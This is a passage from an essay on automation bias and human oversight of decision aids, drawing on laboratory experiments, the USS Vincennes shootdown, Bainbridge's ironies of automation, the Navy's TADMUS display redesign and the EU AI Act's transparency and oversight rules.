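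In a pilot version of this experiment, people gave their own estimate for one apartment, saw the model's estimate, and then moved on to the next apartment. Those who could see how the simple model worked soon began to give first estimates close to the model's, apparently because they had learned its rule. An operator who has used an aid for months may also learn its rule, and then the operator's first opinion is no longer an independent check on the aid.

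Deciding first does not prevent automation bias either. Everyone in the aircraft experiments answered before receiving advice, and some still switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. Deciding first also takes time, which a doctor reading a scan may have but a Patriot crew under missile attack may not.

### How far the laboratory resembles the job

The aids in these experiments failed far more often than most operators would see at work. Skitka's monitor made 12 errors in just over an hour, whereas an aid in regular use may go weeks without an obvious one. If people relax when an aid is consistently accurate, the experiments may underestimate the share of errors that operators miss at work.

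The participants also had little at stake. The people who estimated apartment prices received between $1 and $2.50, and the cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course grade. Professionals have better training and stronger reasons to be careful, but they can still show automation bias. Skitka reports that it persisted in a companion study with two-pilot crews. Wrong suggestions from a computer have also made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience.

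Fear may have a different effect from boredom. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. A remedy that only made crews more suspicious of their computers would not have helped. A survey with a ten-second timer cannot reproduce the stress that crew was under.

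The experiments differ most from real use in the evidence people have for checking the aid. Skitka's students had gauges they knew were accurate, while the pilots of Lion Air flight 610 had displays that contradicted each other. A hospital ward is closer to the experiments, because a doctor who doubts an alert can examine the patient or order a blood test, though both take time.

Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their measure of automation bias because one of the aircraft's features was completely hidden, so people could not tell whether the advice was wrong. That was reasonable for their purpose, but those rounds are closer to the situation of an analyst with a target recommendation and no independent intelligence. Without evidence to separate good suggestions from bad ones, the analyst will reject both at about the same rate, so d/f will be about 1. Overriding the aid then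 lowers the score whenever the aid is right more than half the time.

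## Designing the tool and training its operators

Designers can give operators some of the evidence they need to tell an aid's good advice from its bad. People have argued about how to do this since at least the early 1980s, when computers were taking over more of the work in factories, power stations and aircraft.

### Machines that reason in human terms

Michie and Johnston (1984) argue in *The Creative Computer* that a computer with an important job should work in concepts its users already have. Their main example is a chess program for endings in which a king and queen face a king and rook. Its author, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had the computer work backwards through four million positions and store the best move for each in a table. In 1977 he invited two International Masters to play the queen's side, which can force a win from almost any starting position. They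 tried many times and failed. The program kept moving its king and rook apart, which chess players learn never to do, and nobody could explain why this worked, except to say that the move was in the table.

A program that searches millions of future positions has the opposite problem, because it can print everything it considered but no one could read it all. Michie and Johnston call the region between these extremes the "human window", where a program stores and calculates no more than a person could follow. They want designers to aim for the window from the start, since an explanation added later can't help much if the calculation is unlike anything a person would do. They accept that this reduces performance because computers, unlike people, keep getting cheaper.

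Users don't need to understand how every tool reaches its results. If a program schedules jobs better than a manager can, the manager doesn't need to know how it works as long as the results are satisfactory to them. But if a warning system reports 20 incoming missiles, the officer in charge must be able to find out why it did so.

The chess story is weaker evidence than it looks, because the table was right. The masters failed to win because they understood the ending less well than they thought, not because they had trusted a faulty machine. Michie and Johnston also describe a highly automated steel mill that the Dutch company Estel Hoogovens installed in 1975. Output fell instead of rising. Operators who did not fully understand the control programs waited to step in until something was clearly going wrong, when it was too late to save much production. But the new mill also enclosed the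 steel, so the operators could not see what they were rolling. Letting them see it might have helped as much as teaching them how the control programs worked.

### The practice that automation takes away

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argues that a designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible, which leaves operators the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Operators also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

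Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over from the automation requires skills that fade without use and a sense of what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire that sense. After months of watching, an operator may have to handle an unusual fault with less skill and less information than someone who had been in control all along.

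If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the people monitoring it have no good standard for judging those decisions, and Bainbridge calls their task impossible. She recommends automatic alarms, and either a short period of manual control in each shift or practice in a simulator. She concludes that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators rarely have to intervene.

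Her paper is mostly argument, with few measurements. It concerns industrial plants and aircraft that someone must keep under control from minute to minute, so it applies less directly to a nurse who gets a separate alert about each patient and still examines patients every day.

### Is proven performance enough?

Others hold that users need proof that a tool works and a clear statement of its limits, rather than an explanation of how it works. Wood took a similar view of soldiers and their weapons. The main advantage of this position is that it allows the use of tools nobody can explain. The revised sepsis alert was harder to follow than the original but more accurate, and a strict rule favouring readable programs might have kept it out of hospitals. Most of the experiments also found that explanations did little to help people catch errors.

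Tests cover only the conditions the testers thought of. In other conditions, an operator has to reason from some idea of how the system works. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) called it "a matter of utmost importance" that operators of military command systems have a correct mental model and keep it up to date in a crisis.

Suppose a buyer can choose between an opaque program that is wrong in 2% of cases and a readable one that is wrong in 5%. If reviewers can't catch any of the opaque program's errors, the readable one is better only if they catch more than 60% of its errors without spoiling any right answers. Michie and Johnston would expect a readable program to let reviewers catch that many. Someone who judges programs by proven performance would want the reviewers' catch rate measured, and Bainbridge would ask whether they could keep it up after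 a year of mostly agreeing with the program.

The choice between a more accurate program and a more readable one probably depends most on how much time the user has. A missile crew with one minute can't question a chain of reasoning, so it should have the more accurate program and a short list of situations in which to distrust it. An analyst with an afternoon might well do better with the readable one. Bainbridge accepts that if operators must check individual decisions, the computer has to make those decisions by a method and at a speed people can follow, even if that is less efficient.

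### What the crew of the *Vincennes* misread

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, in the Strait of Hormuz, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracked aircraft and helped to classify them, correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

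Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of people rejecting a correct output under stress. Ding's *Machine Failing* points to a different mistake. The display showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times. If a reading of 10,000 feet becomes 11,000 half a minute later, the aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute. To work this out, an operator must remember the earlier reading, and both readings must come from the same aircraft.

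The crew may have thought the airliner was descending because they were given another aircraft's altitude. Kristen Dotterway, a Navy captain, later reconstructed how Aegis might have changed the airliner's track number, the label the crew used for it. In her reconstruction, a nearby American ship had entered the airliner under a different number, and the computer kept that number and gave the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have got the altitude of the landing aircraft. Another possibility is that someone read the shrinking distance to the airliner as its altitude.

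In both versions the crew consulted the computer and reached the wrong conclusion. If the track number did change, a crew that trusted Aegis completely would have made the same mistake. Congress and the Navy put more weight on stress and on the crew's expectation of an attack, which may have made a report of a descending aircraft easier to believe. The crew had little time to check that report, since about four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

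The engineer Matt Jaffe had foreseen part of the problem. He had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, and in the mid-1970s he worked for RCA, the company that built Aegis. He recalls asking for an indicator of how fast altitude was changing, and ending up screaming at his boss about it.

### The redesigned display

The shootdown led the US Navy to set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that experienced officers in simulated missions near a coast made errors much like those on the *Vincennes*. They confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and connected past events with the wrong aircraft. Some kept their first judgement of a threat throughout the exercise, whatever they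 learned later. So the crew of the *Vincennes* was probably not unusually careless.

The designers left the decisions to the officers and changed how the data appeared. An arrow showed whether an aircraft was climbing, level or descending. A side view plotted its altitude and distance and replayed its path each time an officer selected the aircraft, so officers didn't have to remember earlier readings. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it, such as that the aircraft was carrying a weapon.

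The researchers tested a slightly earlier version with eight teams, focusing on each team's commanding officer and tactical action officer. Each team went through two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the new display added. When the researchers asked which contacts mattered most, teams with the new display named significantly more of the ones independent experts had picked, early and midway through the scenario. Late in the scenario there was no difference, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. With the new display, teams also took more of the required defensive actions on time and asked each other for basic data less often.

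These results are encouraging, but the trial was small, and Morrison and colleagues could not tell which parts of the display had helped. None of their measures of awareness counted neutral aircraft that a team fired on by mistake, the error that had prompted the programme. A crew that recognises threats sooner might also be quicker to fire on an airliner. The officers thought the panel of evidence would help to prevent such mistakes, but the trial did not measure whether it did.

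The trial also revealed a problem with one panel, which used coloured squares to show how closely an aircraft matched known threats. Officers disliked it and did not use it as intended, so the designers dropped it from the next version.

### What each improvement costs

*Showing the tool's state and confidence* takes up the operator's attention. The officers in the Navy's trial were looking at the new display in about two-thirds of the observations, which left them less time for everything else. A confidence score must also be checked against real outcomes, and the review of 106 experiments found no significant benefit from showing one. A direct cue such as the altitude arrow may therefore be a better use of the space.

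*Making failure visible* matters because automation can hide a developing fault by correcting for it. In 1985 an engine on a China Airlines 747 lost power, and the autopilot held the aircraft level for a time. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and dived. Bainbridge wants automatic systems to "fail obviously" rather than decline gradually, and to warn of unusual trends. Such systems produce more alarms, though. In the first few minutes of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, between 100 and 200 alarms went off, and the operators could not pick out the important ones. If a system stops as soon as it leaves its limits, operators also lose any help it could still have given.

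Removing settings that people get wrong is often better than telling them to be careful. According to *Perspectives on Human Error*, the psychologist Fitts and a colleague found that pilots misread instruments and operated the wrong controls relatively often because of how designers had laid them out. The proximity fuze avoided time-setting errors because no one had to set a time. But a tool without settings is hard to adapt. Army bombardiers made the Norden sight work in faster aircraft by entering data they knew to be false, which they could not have done with a sight that filled in its own data.

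*Testing in conditions of use* takes money and time, and can show that an expensive product isn't ready. The General Accounting Office reviewed the testing of Aegis before the shootdown and reported three weeks after it. Ding recounts that threats in the sea tests came from a predictable area, and that crews could guess when one was coming because other aircraft left the range. Software makes testing harder because every update makes earlier results less certain. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert, in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, discuss the conflict between delivering military software quickly and testing it properly. The makers of the proximity fuze tested samples from each batch, which is a reasonable model for software updates too, though simulating a battle takes longer than firing a shell.

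*Rehearsing failures* requires simulators and working hours. Boeing's promised discount to Southwest shows how much avoiding simulator training can be worth to a company. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but Bainbridge thinks that trainees need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody knows about, so she recommends teaching general strategies and having trainees practise them on faults that only the trainer knows about. She finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

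Giving the hard task to specialists makes the best use of scarce skill, as it did with lead bombardiers. But one specialist's mistake then affects everyone who follows, and the others get out of practice. Simplifying the tool for everyone avoids both problems, but usually makes it somewhat less accurate or flexible. A fast-growing organisation probably has to simplify, because it can't train specialists quickly enough.

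### Who hears about faults

Operators find faults that designers missed, but their reports often arrive when the design is hard to change. Ding blames the "waterfall" method of buying software, in which the military writes its requirements, a contractor designs and builds the program, and operators try it near the end. Jaffe recalls that RCA sent the Navy a requirements document for Aegis and got one meeting of a few hours in return. The 153-page official report on the shootdown mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

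Ding finds a similar pattern in the Patriot shootdowns and in the collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* with a tanker in 2017, which killed ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. He contrasts these cases with the use of Kessel Run's software during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Kessel Run, an Air Force unit, revised its programs repeatedly with users' help.

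Ding's argument is convincing for the missing altitude indicator, since more training could not have added one to the screen. But three accidents and one success are too few to show how much the purchasing method matters in general, and many systems bought the same way have presumably had no serious accident. Ding also accepts that even operators who take part from the start can't foresee every use.

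User feedback remains slow. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports that requesting and receiving users' comments through formal exercises can take up to 180 days. Even then, project offices often put costs and schedules ahead of the changes users want. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has backed a faster process for buying software.

But speed is not enough if the maker decides which complaints to believe. The Bureau of Ordnance received many reports of problems with its torpedoes and blamed the crews. It would be better to send users' reports to an independent office as well as to the maker, and to let that office run its own tests and warn other users directly. The office would need expert staff, and many of the problems it investigated would turn out to be operator mistakes. This burden seems modest, given that tests with a fishing net settled the argument over the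 torpedo's depth.

### Secrecy and the operator's share of it

Arthur Kantrowitz argued in a 1989 essay, *The Weapon of Openness*, that secrecy weakens the country that relies on it. Outside experts can't point out mistakes in a secret project, and insiders who spot one can't call on outsiders for support. The more powerful side then tends to win disputes, and the errors that last longest are those that powerful people would be embarrassed to admit. Secrecy also hides waste and incompetence. Kantrowitz allowed that secrecy can work well for a short time, because people who have just come from open institutions bring good habits with them.

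The torpedo exploder and the proximity fuze fit Kantrowitz's argument rather well. Newport had worked in isolation for almost two decades when the war began, whereas the fuze's developers were civilian scientists recruited for the emergency. But two cases don't establish a rule, and Kantrowitz gave few examples himself. Some secret organisations have lasted for decades without obvious decline. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the United States, probably discovered an important codebreaking technique years before academics published it. Private companies also develop successful products in secret.

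The security argument for secrecy is that an enemy who knows how a tool works can copy, jam or avoid it. Knowing the tool's limits helps the enemy too. A pilot who knew that anti-aircraft predictors assumed straight flight would change course, and an enemy who knew that a Patriot battery lost its targets after 20 hours could have timed an attack for that point.

As a compromise, designers can tell operators a tool's limits and signs of failure but keep its mechanism secret. Often an instruction without an explanation is enough, such as to restart a Patriot battery every eight hours or to set a torpedo ten feet shallower.

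Even this middle course has drawbacks. A secret shared by 100,000 users will not stay secret for long, so the owner should assume that the enemy will learn any limit in the manual, and should fix the worst ones quickly. An instruction given without a reason is also easier to ignore under pressure or to misapply. And because someone has to find the limits first, the middle course works only if independent testers are also told the secret. If only the maker's staff may test the tool, operators will get only the maker's opinion of it.

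### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires something similar of civilian systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, users must be able to interpret the system's output, and the provider must supply instructions that state its purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes being able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Neither article requires the provider to publish the system's formula.

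These duties do not apply yet. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army could buy a target recommender without meeting either article. Its defence ministry could still write the same requirements into the contract. It could classify the resulting information and still give operators the error rates and limits they need.
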